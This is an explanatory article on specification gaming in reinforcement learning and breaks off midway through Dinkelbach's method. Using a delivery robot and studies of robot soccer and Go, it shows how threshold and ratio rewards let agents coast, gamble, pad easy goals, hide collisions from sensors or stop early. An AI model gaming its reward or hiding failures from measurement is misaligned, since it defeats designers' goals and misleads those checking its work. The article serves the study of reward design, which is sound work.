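# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning: how agents exploit conditional and ratio rewards, and how to design rewards that resist it

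## What is specification gaming, and what are conditional and ratio rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. People write the rule that produces the score, hoping that a high score will go with a job well done. Specification gaming happens when the program raises its score without doing the job, or while doing it badly. Many kinds of scoring rule are vulnerable to this, and two common kinds are each vulnerable in their own way. A conditional reward is given only when some condition holds; for example, a robot might get a bonus only if it makes at least ten deliveries per collision. A ratio reward is one quantity divided by another, such as deliveries divided by collisions.

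### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, the learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose state might be the position of the dirt and of the objects in its way.

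Rewards come from people, directly or indirectly. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes a human expert who gives positive rewards for desirable actions and negative rewards for undesirable ones. Training can take millions of steps, so instead of an expert watching each one, a designer usually writes a formula in advance and a computer applies it at every step.

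A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game or a working shift, and the return is the total reward over the episode:

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. Many algorithms also discount, which means that they multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. The examples below ignore discounting and treat the return as a plain sum. Chance usually plays some part in what happens, so the quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return, the average over many episodes. The agent tries things, at first more or less at random, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards the actions that led to high returns.

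The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for the starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This matters for conditional and ratio rewards because they can depend on earlier events. Suppose a robot's bonus depends on how many collisions it has had since the start of the shift, but its state holds only its position. Two moments that look identical to the agent can then lead to different rewards. Designers usually fix this by adding the running totals, here goals and collisions so far, to the state, which is called state augmentation.

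Qian, Weng and Tan (2023) point out in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function both guides the agent during training and defines what counts as correct behaviour afterwards. These two purposes can conflict. A reward given only on success is easy to write down, but learning from it may be unacceptably slow on a long task. Designers therefore add shaping rewards for progress along the way. These speed up learning, but they also give the agent more sources of reward other than the task itself.

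### When the reward and the task come apart

The designer has an intended objective, which formal papers call the true reward. The agent is trained only on a proxy reward, the formula actually written down. The mathematical paper *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats it as the common case in practice that a designer has a goal and gives a separate learning agent a signal meant to reflect it.

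Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulation to show how far a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward. A cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty. The true reward is the number of units of dirt that reach the bin.

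Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that always delivered it scored 23.9. The first put nothing in the bin, while the second put in an average of 3.6 units. Osei then trained a neural network for 500 episodes on the sensor's count, plus a shaping reward to help it navigate. It ended up covering two of the dirty cells and delivering nothing. This is a toy example with a deliberate loophole, and the training used a single layout, so we can't infer from it how often agents exploit loophole rewards. It does show that the agent needs no incentive to use the loophole beyond the reward itself.

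*Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual definition of this behaviour: it "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly hard, the agent flipped the red block over. This raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

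Krakovna and colleagues argue that the flip is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the stated objective. They consider it a failure for someone who wants the blocks stacked, but they blame the reward design and not the algorithm. Reward design matters more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may well find the flip, while a weak one may never find it and may settle for something closer to real stacking.

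This also means that nobody can identify gaming from the behaviour and the reward alone. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with Move 37 in a game against Lee Sedol. That too was an unexpected way to score well, but people welcomed it because the designers wanted the program to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues place the Lego flip and Move 37 on one spectrum, and admit that they have no objective way to decide where on it gaming begins.

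### Neighbouring terms

Many authors use "reward hacking" for what others call "specification gaming", and usage is inconsistent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also does so, but then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking.

*AI Finds A Way* also makes a more useful division, based on where the loophole is. Sometimes the scoring rule is flawed, so the agent can score well through legal behaviour that defeats the purpose, and the fix is a new reward. At other times the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing wall that needs repair. The boundary is fuzzy, but the problems with conditional and ratio rewards are mostly in the scoring rule, so an agent can exploit these rewards even in a simulator with no bugs.

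Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward, such as the reward function's code or the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude gaming a reward function from this definition. Real cases can be hard to classify. Osei's rug, for example, works by hiding dirt from a sensor. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" more broadly and include avoiding tampering among the problems to solve.

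Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a wrong goal from a correct reward and pursues it competently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game that rewarded an agent if and only if it collected a coin. The agent instead learned to go to the end of the level, which coincided with collecting the coin during training but not afterwards. The reward total often distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, because an agent that games its reward scores well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward.

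### The delivery robot

An invented example makes the different reward forms easier to compare. A robot carries parcels around a warehouse. Each delivery is a goal, and each time the robot bumps into something is a collision. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and the robot has only four possible policies.

| Policy | Behaviour | Expected goals per episode | Expected collisions per episode |
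|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | Stays where it is | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Makes a rare, very careful trip | 2 | 0.1 |
| Brisk | Works steadily at a sensible speed | 40 | 4 |
| Reckless | Drives as fast as it can | 60 | 12 |

The designer wants the robot to be brisk. A timid robot leaves almost all the parcels on the shelf. A reckless one delivers 20 more parcels than a brisk one but has eight more collisions, which this designer considers a bad trade. The robot's training reflects these preferences only if the designer manages to put them into the reward.

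There are four natural ways to try. In the table, G stands for goals and C for collisions in an episode.

| Form | What the designer writes | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Reward = G / C | What to pay when C is zero |
| Threshold | A fixed bonus if G / C is at least 10, otherwise nothing | The threshold, the bonus, and what to do when C is zero |
| Linear penalty | Reward = G − p × C | The collision price p |
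| Constraint | Reward = G, with expected collisions of at most d per episode | The limit d |

At its expected figures, brisk has a ratio reward of 40 / 4 = 10, which just meets the threshold, so brisk also earns the bonus. Under a linear penalty of 5 per collision, brisk earns 40 − 20 = 20. Under a constraint of at most four collisions, brisk is allowed and earns 40.

The figures are averages over many episodes. Timid's 0.1 collisions means that about one episode in ten has a collision and the rest have none. The average reward under the linear penalty can be calculated from these figures, because the average of G − p × C is the average of G minus p times the average of C. The same isn't true of the ratio, because the average of G / C generally differs from average goals divided by average collisions, and G / C is undefined in an episode without collisions.

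The linear penalty also fits standard reinforcement learning best. The designer can give a reward of +1 at each delivery and −p at each collision, and these add up to the intended return. A ratio of totals, or a test on such a ratio, can't be split into per-step rewards this way, so the simplest approach is to give the whole reward when the episode ends. Conditional rewards don't always have to wait until then. The Lego reward applied its condition at every step, counting height only while the arm was off the block.

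*Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies a ratio that control theorists call efficiency, which is the expected long-run ratio of accumulated reward to accumulated cost. Its motivating example is a cleaning robot that should collect more trash while saving energy. If every step costs 1, efficiency is the long-run average reward. When the designer knows all the transition probabilities and every state is reachable from every other, an existing method finds the most efficient policy by converting the problem into a linear program, which computers solve easily. But the definition requires every action to have a positive cost. Energy use more or less meets that condition, while collisions don't, because a robot can go a whole episode without one.

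The constraint row comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In practice it is similar to a linear penalty. Osei explains that the limit is typically enforced by multiplying the cost by a weight and subtracting the result from the reward. Some methods keep adjusting the weight during training, but Osei fixed it at 2, which makes it a linear penalty. To set a constraint, the designer has to know how many collisions are tolerable, whereas setting a linear penalty requires knowing how many deliveries one collision is worth.

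### Why designers reach for ratios and thresholds

Qian and colleagues observe that a problem often comes with a measure of overall performance before anyone designs a reward. Data centres use power usage effectiveness, the total energy a site draws divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Investors use the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's excess return by its volatility, and online advertisers track cost per action. The simplest measure, according to Qian and colleagues, is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the whole attempt succeeded. Pass marks and sales quotas are judgements of this kind, based on whether a number reaches a threshold.

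Such measures are useful. Deliveries per collision lets a manager compare a robot that worked two hours with one that worked ten, which neither raw count would allow. A threshold defines what is good enough and is easy to put into a contract or explain to a safety inspector. If the warehouse is going to report "at least ten deliveries per collision" to its insurer anyway, training the robot on exactly that seems honest.

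A threshold still sets how many deliveries one collision is worth, even though both forms seem to spare the designer that choice. Whenever there is at least one collision, G / C ≥ 10 is the same condition as G − 10 × C ≥ 0, so a designer who sets the threshold at ten has weighted one collision as heavily as ten deliveries, probably without meaning to. With a linear penalty, the designer has to choose this weight before training starts, and any choice looks arbitrary, or callous if the robot might bump into people.

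## How does a reward paid only above a threshold change what an agent does?

Suppose the warehouse designer gives the delivery robot a reward of 1 at the end of each episode if it made at least 10 times as many deliveries as collisions, and nothing otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of meeting that condition. Deliveries and collisions affect training only when they change that probability.

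The condition is easier to follow if we track one number, the slack, defined as G − 10 × C. The robot earns the bonus if its slack is zero or more when the shift ends. It gets the same bonus for a final slack of 40 as for 0, and no bonus at either −1 or −100. This allows at least five exploits.

### Five exploits

The simplest policy is to do nothing. A parked robot makes no deliveries and has no collisions. Because 0 is at least 10 × 0, the robot earns the bonus every time. The table gives each policy's chance of earning the bonus, assuming that the policy makes the same number of deliveries in every episode and that collisions happen at random at a constant rate.

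| Policy | Goals | Expected collisions | Most collisions allowed | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Timid | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Brisk | 40 | 4 | 4 | 63% |
| Reckless | 60 | 12 | 6 | 5% |

The policy the designer wants comes third. Brisk meets the threshold on average, but about 37% of brisk episodes have five or more collisions.

The obvious fix is to require at least ten deliveries as well. The parked and timid policies then earn nothing, and brisk has the best chance of the four of earning the reward. But so far we have assumed that the robot keeps to one policy for the whole shift. A real agent can change how it drives during the shift. The other four exploits all depend on this, and the fix doesn't stop any of them.

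A robot with 10 goals and 1 collision has a slack of 0, so it is certain to get the bonus if it parks for the rest of the shift. One more collision would take the slack to −10, and the robot would need ten more deliveries to recover. More driving only adds risk, so the robot parks, which is called coasting. A brisk robot gets to about this point a quarter of the way through its shift, so the designer loses around 30 deliveries. Under the table's assumptions, a robot that drives briskly until its tenth delivery has had at most one collision in 74% of episodes and can then park with the bonus secured, whereas driving briskly all day earns the bonus in only 63%. After a bad start, the coasting robot can also keep driving and try to recover.

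A robot with 60 goals and 2 collisions has a margin of 40, so near the end of the shift it can have four more collisions and still get the bonus. The bonus doesn't reward collisions, so the robot's behavior depends on the rest of the reward. If the designer has added a small reward for speed or a small penalty for energy use, cutting corners increases the robot's total reward. Without such a term, the robot may still become careless, because nothing in its training discourages these four collisions.

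The agent gives up when it can no longer reach the threshold. Suppose the robot has reached 10 goals and had 5 collisions, with time for only 10 more goals. It needs 50 goals but can finish with at most 20, so its return will be zero whatever it does. It then has no incentive to avoid collisions or reach more goals. This is a bad property for a safety measure, because the robot has the least reason to be careful in the episodes that have already gone worst.

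Finally, the robot can take a risk that a linear penalty would discourage. Suppose it has 9 goals and 1 collision, with one trip left. A safe route succeeds with probability 0.3 and never collides, while a shortcut succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise collides. One more goal earns the bonus, so the expected reward is 0.6 for the shortcut and 0.3 for the safe route. Under a linear penalty of 3 per collision, the safe route's expected reward is still 0.3, but the shortcut's falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

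The linear penalty favours the safe route whenever a collision is penalised by more than 0.75. With a threshold of ten, the robot takes the shortcut, even though the matching linear penalty of 10 would make that route worth −3.4. The robot misses the same bonus whether it collides or fails a safe trip, so a collision adds no further loss.

### Thresholded-rewards problems

In *Thresholded Rewards*, McMillen and Veloso (2007), who worked on robot soccer at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a theory of how to act well under this kind of reward. They wanted the behaviour described above. A soccer team that is losing near the end should attack even if this makes it more likely to concede, because losing by three is no worse than losing by one. Their robots already did this using hand-written rules about the score and the clock, but the researchers wanted an algorithm to work out the best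 rule.

They define a thresholded-rewards problem as a triple (M, f, h), where M is an ordinary Markov decision process, f is a threshold function and h is the number of time steps. The agent acts in M for h steps while accumulating a total of intermediate reward, such as its own goals minus the opponent's. Its only actual reward is f(total), which it receives at the end. For a match, f is 1 for a positive total, 0 for a tie and −1 for a negative total. McMillen's doctoral thesis, *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems* (2009), adds a version that gives a reward of 1 if the total reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. The robot's original bonus is an example of this version, with +1 for a delivery, −10 for a collision and a required total of 0.

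The best policy generally depends on the time left and the total so far, as well as on the ordinary state. To see why, suppose the robot can take only the two routes from the gambling example and already has 1 collision. Each entry gives the robot's best choice for the next trip and its chance of earning the bonus.

| Goals so far | One trip left | Two trips left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Park or safe route: 1 | Park or safe route: 1 |
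| 9 | Shortcut: 0.6 | Safe route: 0.72 |
| 8 | Anything: 0 | Shortcut: 0.36 |

With 9 goals reached and two trips left, the robot should try the safe route first. That route succeeds with probability 0.3, and if it fails, the robot can still take the shortcut on the last trip, so its chance of earning the bonus is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Taking the shortcut first gives a chance of 0.6, because a collision would put the bonus out of reach. At the same position and score, the robot should therefore take the safe route with two trips left and the shortcut with one.

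McMillen and Veloso find the best policy in the general case by state augmentation. Each state s of M becomes many states (s, t, r), one for every possible combination of steps left t and running total r. The agent starts at (s₀, h, 0). Each action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities as before, while t falls by 1 and r changes by the intermediate reward the agent has just collected. The reward in the new process is zero until t = 0, when it is f(r). The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard methods apply. Because t always falls, the algorithm can start with the final rewards and work backwards one step at a time, as in the table above, calculating each state's value only once.

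Running time is a bigger problem. If M has |S| states and |A| actions, and m is the largest intermediate reward in one step, the running time grows in proportion to |A| × |S|² × h² × m. Doubling the length of the episode therefore roughly quadruples the running time. This is still fairly fast for a reward that depends on the past. McMillen notes that a general method for rewards that depend on the whole history can produce an exponentially larger problem. Here, a running total summarises all the history that matters.

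### What the best policy looks like

The 2007 paper's example is a simplified soccer match of 120 steps. Each step has three possible states: our team scores, the opponents score, or nobody does. Our team can choose between three styles of play.

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Expected change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
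| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

The balanced play is best for goal difference at every step. A team that always uses it wins 44.2% of matches, loses 44.2% and ties the rest. The optimal policy for winning uses all three plays. It wins about 50% of matches, loses 35% and ties 15%, for an expected final reward of 0.1457.

The policy does this by making choices that look bad if judged by the running total. A team one goal down with one step left has a 5% chance of equalising with balanced play and 25% with offensive play. Offensive play is also ten times as likely to concede, but that no longer matters. A team one goal up at the same moment cuts its chance of conceding from 5% to 2% by playing defensively. Earlier in the match, the policy switches to offensive or defensive play only when the goal difference is large, and the difference required shrinks as time runs out. Once one side leads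 by more goals than there are steps left, no action can change the result, so every style of play is equally good. Similarly, collisions don't affect the delivery robot's reward when it is well ahead, and nothing it does makes a difference when the bonus is out of reach.

McMillen and Veloso then generated 5,000 random problems of the same form, in which the opponents were more likely to score than the team, whichever play it chose. The policies that maximised expected goal difference had an average final reward of −0.0659, so they lost more often than they won. The policies that maximised the final reward averaged 0.1971. This is the difference between the chances of winning and losing, so the paper's description of it as winning "with high probability" is generous. It is still a large improvement for a weaker team, and it comes entirely from choosing when to take risks.

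Most of the benefit of taking the score and the clock into account comes late in an episode. On 60 of these problems, a simplified policy that ignored both until 80 steps remained averaged 0.1612, against 0.1699 for the optimal policy. McMillen also calculated that a single suboptimal choice in the soccer example loses far more reward near the end. A designer who checks only the early part of an episode could easily miss the effect of a threshold.

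These results were calculated in toy models, but McMillen also measured real robots. Teams of three AIBO robot dogs played 24 ten-minute games against an opponent using a normal formation. In 12 games, McMillen's team also used the normal formation, scoring 35 goals and conceding 42. In the other 12, all three robots defended, and the team scored nothing and conceded 22. From these figures, his algorithm produced a policy of switching to all-out defence whenever the team was ahead, regardless of the margin or the time. This is an extreme form of coasting, since the team stops scoring altogether. McMillen treats the result as a proof of concept because he had few goals to work from and didn't test the policy extensively on the robots, three of which broke during the experiments.

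AlphaGo and its successors are Go programs trained to maximise the chance of winning, regardless of the margin. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), such programs choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. A follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), explains that the chance of winning doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones when it is very high or very low. Rewarding only the win therefore leads to weak moves in both won and lost positions.

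### When the agent can't see its running totals

McMillen and Veloso's algorithm assumes the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn from experience instead, but it needs the same extra information. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including the remaining time in the agent's input for any task with a deadline. Handling time limits properly led to significant improvements in that paper's experiments.

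Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, similarly add the running total, which they call "stock", to the state. They point out that for many objectives other than the expected return, no policy based on the ordinary state alone is optimal. Adding the stock often fixes this and avoids training an agent on its entire history, which can be intractable. They tested the idea in small grid worlds and the video game Pong, where they could get a single trained agent to finish with different scores, chosen in advance, by changing the starting stock.

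The delivery robot is worse at earning the bonus when it can't see its totals. If it has one trip left, 1 collision, and an equal chance of having 9 or 10 goals, the safe route gives it a 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 chance of the bonus. The shortcut gives 0.6 and parking gives 0.5, so it takes the safe route. A robot that could see its totals would take the shortcut at 9 goals and park at 10, for a chance of 0.8. Hiding the totals makes the robot drive more sensibly here, because it can't tell when to park and when to take the shortcut. But this is a weak safeguard. If the robot had 9 goals in more than about 57% of these situations, it would take the shortcut every time, even when it had 10 goals and could have secured the bonus by parking. An agent with a memory might also learn to keep count itself.

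A different problem arises when the agent takes totals into account but has to estimate them. McMillen studied this using reCAPTCHA, a service that asked web users to type out distorted words to prove they were human and used their answers to transcribe scanned books. In his model, a controller has to get a set number of words transcribed within 1,000 challenges. It gains 1 for a correct answer to an unknown word and loses 2 for a wrong one, but normally can't determine which it has received. It can also do the equivalent of parking by showing a user two words whose spelling is already known, which makes no progress and carries no risk.

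McMillen let the controller check its true reward on every k-th challenge and estimate its total from the average. When the estimate was too high, the controller started showing known words before it had reached the target, and then missed it. He calls this strategy "complacent", and it was a particular problem when the target was easy. A deliberately low estimate, the bottom of a 95% confidence interval, worked better at almost every setting. With a check on every tenth challenge, it came close to the best possible result for a controller that reconsiders its choice only every ten challenges. A faulty collision sensor could cause the same mistake in the delivery robot. If the robot fails to detect some of its collisions, it will stop too soon, and the designer will get neither the deliveries nor the safety record.

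### Adding a linear term

A natural response to a reward that is flat on both sides of the threshold is to give it a slope. McMillen tries this with an objective he calls threshold-plus-linear. A win by n points pays k + n − 1, a tie pays 0, and a loss pays −k whatever the margin. The larger k is, the more winning matters relative to the margin.

He tested it on a simulated game of Capture the Flag between teams of five. The table shows his calculated results against two opponents, one with a balanced line-up and one with four attackers and no defenders. "Lead" is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, and "margin" is the average winning margin.

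| Objective | Balanced: lead | Balanced: margin | Attacking: lead | Attacking: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.131 | 1.34 | 0.629 | 2.42 |
| k = 1 | 0.022 | 1.76 | 0.595 | 3.29 |
| k = 5 | 0.131 | 1.35 | 0.612 | 3.17 |
| k = 10 | 0.131 | 1.35 | 0.616 | 3.13 |

With k = 10, the team wins by more against the weak opponent, and its chance of winning falls only slightly. Against the balanced opponent, it plays almost exactly as it would if only winning were rewarded. With k = 1, the team keeps trying to score more points when it should be protecting a narrow lead.

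The linear term stops the team from easing off once a win is certain. But it applies only to wins, so a team that can no longer avoid defeat still gains nothing by playing well, and a team that is narrowly behind still has a reason to gamble. For the delivery robot, the designer could apply the linear term on both sides of the threshold by giving a reward of G − p × C in every episode, plus a bonus of k if the condition holds. Every collision then lowers the reward by at least p, even when the robot is far above the threshold or can no longer reach it.

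Whether the robot coasts or gambles now depends on the size of the bonus, k. With a penalty of 3 per collision, a robot at 10 goals and 1 collision earns another 30 − 3 × 3 = 21 on average by driving briskly for the rest of the shift, so it keeps working if k is below 21. In the gambling example, the shortcut is worth −0.6 + 0.6k and the safe route 0.3 + 0.3k, so the robot still gambles if k is above 3. A bonus small enough to be harmless therefore adds little to the linear penalty. The designer also has to choose the penalty per collision separately from the threshold. If the designer reused the threshold's 10, the remaining brisk driving would earn 30 − 10 × 3 = 0 on average, and the robot would gain nothing by continuing to drive instead of parking.

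### When a threshold is the right objective

Sometimes the designer cares only whether the total passes the threshold. A league match is the clearest case, and McMillen also suggests election campaigns and saving a set sum for retirement. In such cases, coasting and gambling are good strategies, and a smoother reward can make the agent worse at its job. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* warns that rewarding a program like AlphaGo for its score difference would weaken it, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

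*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a compromise used in the Go program KataGo. It adds a score term to the usual reward for winning, partly to make the program more useful for analysing human games. The term levels off as the score moves far from the program's current estimate. The reward therefore encourages KataGo to pick up easy points without risking the game for an unlikely landslide.

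To decide whether a threshold suits the warehouse, the designer can compare outcomes that the threshold treats as equal. It treats a shift with 10 deliveries and 1 collision the same as one with 40 deliveries and 4 collisions, and once the robot has failed, it treats 5 collisions the same as 12. This designer cares about both differences, so the threshold is the wrong objective. If the main concern is to cap collisions, a constraint expresses that more directly.

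Even in sport, the right threshold may be winning the tournament rather than the more obvious one of winning each game. McMillen points out that a team trying to win a tournament may do best to accept a lower chance of winning one game to improve its chances in later ones. A team rewarded separately for each game would have no reason to do this.

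## How can an agent raise a ratio without doing the task better?

Suppose the warehouse designer drops the threshold and rewards the delivery robot with its number of deliveries divided by its number of collisions. There is then no point beyond which better performance earns nothing. After the first collision, every further delivery raises the reward and every further collision lowers it, but the ratio still favours the wrong policy.

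| Policy | Expected goals | Expected collisions | Goals per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Brisk | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Reckless | 60 | 12 | 5 |

The timid policy scores twice as high as the brisk one while delivering a twentieth of the parcels. The ratio doesn't depend on how much work the robot does, so 2 goals with 0.1 collisions, 200 with 10, and 20,000 with 1,000 all score 20. If each policy is plotted as a point, with collisions on the horizontal axis and goals on the vertical axis, its ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Moving further out along the same line means more goals and proportionally more collisions, which doesn't raise the robot's score.

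This property lets a manager compare a two-hour shift with a ten-hour one. It is harmless when someone else decides how much the robot works, but here the robot's policy determines that.

### Ways to raise the ratio

The simplest way is to do less of the task. Suppose the timid robot could make one more trip, with a 6% chance of a collision. Under a linear penalty, the trip is worth making if the penalty is below about 16.7 goals per collision. But it would bring the robot's expected totals to 3 goals and 0.16 collisions, lowering the ratio from 20 to 18.75. An extra trip raises the ratio only if the trip's own goals per collision exceed the ratio without it. The robot therefore maximizes its ratio by making only the safest trips and skipping all the others, however useful.

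An agent can also pad the numerator with easy goals. Suppose the reward counts any parcel that a robot moves between marked shelves, and two of those shelves stand side by side. Forty moves between them might cause only 0.4 collisions, for a ratio of 100. If the robot then did its normal brisk round as well, it would have 80 goals and 4.4 collisions, and the ratio would drop to about 18, so the ratio rewards it for skipping the real deliveries. A linear penalty counts the easy goals too, so it doesn't prevent padding. But with a penalty of 5 per collision, the easy moves alone earn 38 and both jobs together earn 58, so a robot with time for both still delivers the real parcels.

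A third way to raise the ratio is to keep collisions out of the count. If the bump sensor misses half of a brisk robot's four collisions, the measured ratio doubles to 20. If the software counts continuous contact as one collision, the robot can scrape along a shelf and raise the ratio to 40. Any reward that relies on a faulty sensor has this weakness, but a ratio makes it worse. Under a linear penalty, each hidden collision adds the same amount to the reward, while under the ratio, a robot with 40 goals and four collisions gains 3.3 by hiding one collision, another 6.7 by hiding a second, and another 20 by hiding a third.

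Finally, the robot can stop while its ratio is high. Suppose it has been lucky and has 30 goals and 1 collision, for a ratio of 30. If it drives briskly for the rest of the shift, it will reach ten more goals and have one more collision on average. Assuming that collisions happen at random at a constant rate, its final ratio will average about 25. Parking keeps the ratio at 30, so the robot scores better by skipping the ten remaining trips, even though they are no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

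A bad start has the opposite effect, leaving the robot with less reason to be careful, as with the threshold. For a robot with 20 goals, a second collision cuts the ratio of goals to collisions from 20 to 10, while an eleventh cuts it only from 2 to about 1.8.

### Dividing by zero

The ratio is undefined for a shift without collisions, so the designer has to decide what reward such a shift gets. Nine out of ten timid shifts have no collisions.

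A common patch is to add a small constant to the denominator, but the choice of constant can reverse which behavior scores higher. If the constant is 0.01, a shift with 1 goal and no collisions earns 1 / 0.01 = 100, while a shift with 40 goals and 4 collisions earns 40 / 4.01, or about 10. If the constant is 1, the same shifts earn 1 and 8.

The next table shows what each policy earns per shift on average, again with collisions at random and a fixed number of goals.

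| Policy | Adding 0.01 | Adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | 181 | 1.9 |
| Brisk | 86 | 9.8 |
| Reckless | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Brisk's 86 is misleading because 73 of those points come from the roughly 2% of brisk shifts with no collisions, each of which earns 40 / 0.01 = 4,000. A learning algorithm would respond mostly to these few lucky shifts, so its training would be noisy as well as aimed at the wrong goal.

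Adding 1 works here because 1 happens to fall between about 0.11 and 12, the range of constants for which brisk scores highest when we apply the formula to the expected totals. Below that range, timid scores highest. Above it, reckless does, because the constant is so large relative to the collisions that the reward depends almost entirely on goals. The choice of constant therefore determines how much collisions matter, but the designer has no obvious way to tell how much weight a given constant puts on them.

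The Sharpe ratio, used in finance, can also have a zero denominator, because it divides by the standard deviation of an investment's returns, which is zero for a riskless investment. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) assigns every zero-variance policy a very large variance so that its algorithm never selects one. This does little harm there, because the best risk-free reward has already been subtracted and a riskless policy can't earn more than that. The same rule would work badly in a warehouse, because a robot that delivered 40 parcels without touching anything would get almost no reward.

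Much of the theory assumes a positive denominator, as does the definition of efficiency that Chen and colleagues use, but the number of collisions can be zero. Suttle, Koppel and Liu (2022), in *Policy Gradient for Ratio Optimization*, study the Omega ratio, which divides an investor's expected gain above a target by the expected shortfall below it. Their guarantees require every policy to have some risk of a shortfall. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *No Regret Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Online Scheduling with Multi-Stage Tasks*, assume a minimum cost at every step. They cap the ratio at the largest possible reward per step divided by that minimum cost, so the cap goes to infinity as the minimum goes to zero.

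### The average of ratios and the ratio of averages

Even when every shift has a collision, "goals per collision" can mean two things. The designer can calculate the ratio for each shift and average the results, or divide total goals by total collisions across all shifts.

Suppose two new policies both make 10 deliveries every shift. Policy A has 2 collisions every shift. Policy B has 1 collision in half of its shifts and 9 in the other half.

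| Policy | Average collisions | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5.56 | 2 |

Over 100 shifts, both policies deliver 1,000 parcels, but A has 200 collisions and B has 500. B still has the higher average ratio per shift, so using that average as the reward favors erratic driving. Going from 2 collisions to 1 raises a shift's ratio by 5, while going from 2 to 9 lowers it by only 3.9, so B's good shifts more than make up for its bad ones.

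Unfortunately, the average of the ratios is also the easiest measure to code. If the program calculates G / C at the end of each episode and uses it as the reward, the expected return is that average. To maximise the ratio of the averages, the algorithm has to track average goals and average collisions across many episodes.

Longer episodes reduce the difference between the two measures. If an episode lasted 100 independent shifts instead of one, B would have close to 500 collisions in almost every episode, and both measures would be near 2. Longer episodes wouldn't help with the robot's choice between timid and brisk, because timid also has the better ratio of averages.

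### Dinkelbach's method

Maximising a ratio of averages is equivalent to maximising the numerator minus a particular constant times the denominator. Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, gave the standard method for finding that constant, building on a theorem by Jagannathan. According to *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025), Isbell and Marlow had already used the approach for ratios of linear functions, and Dinkelbach extended it to nonlinear ones.

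The reasoning is short. Let G and C be a policy's expected goals and collisions, and let λ be the highest ratio that any policy can reach. Then G / C ≤ λ for every policy. If C is positive, we can multiply both sides by it and rearrange:

G − λ × C ≤ 0

If λ is the best achievable ratio G / C, the policy that achieves it makes G − λ × C exactly zero, and every policy with a worse ratio makes it negative. So the policy that maximises G / C also maximises G − λ × C. *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues, 1976) states that λ is the best ratio if and only if the maximum of G − λ × C is zero.

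The difficulty is that nobody knows λ in advance. Dinkelbach's method finds it by repeated guessing:

1. Start with any price, such as the ratio of a policy you already have.
2. Find the policy that maximises goals minus the price times collisions.
3. Calculate that policy's ratio and make it the new price.
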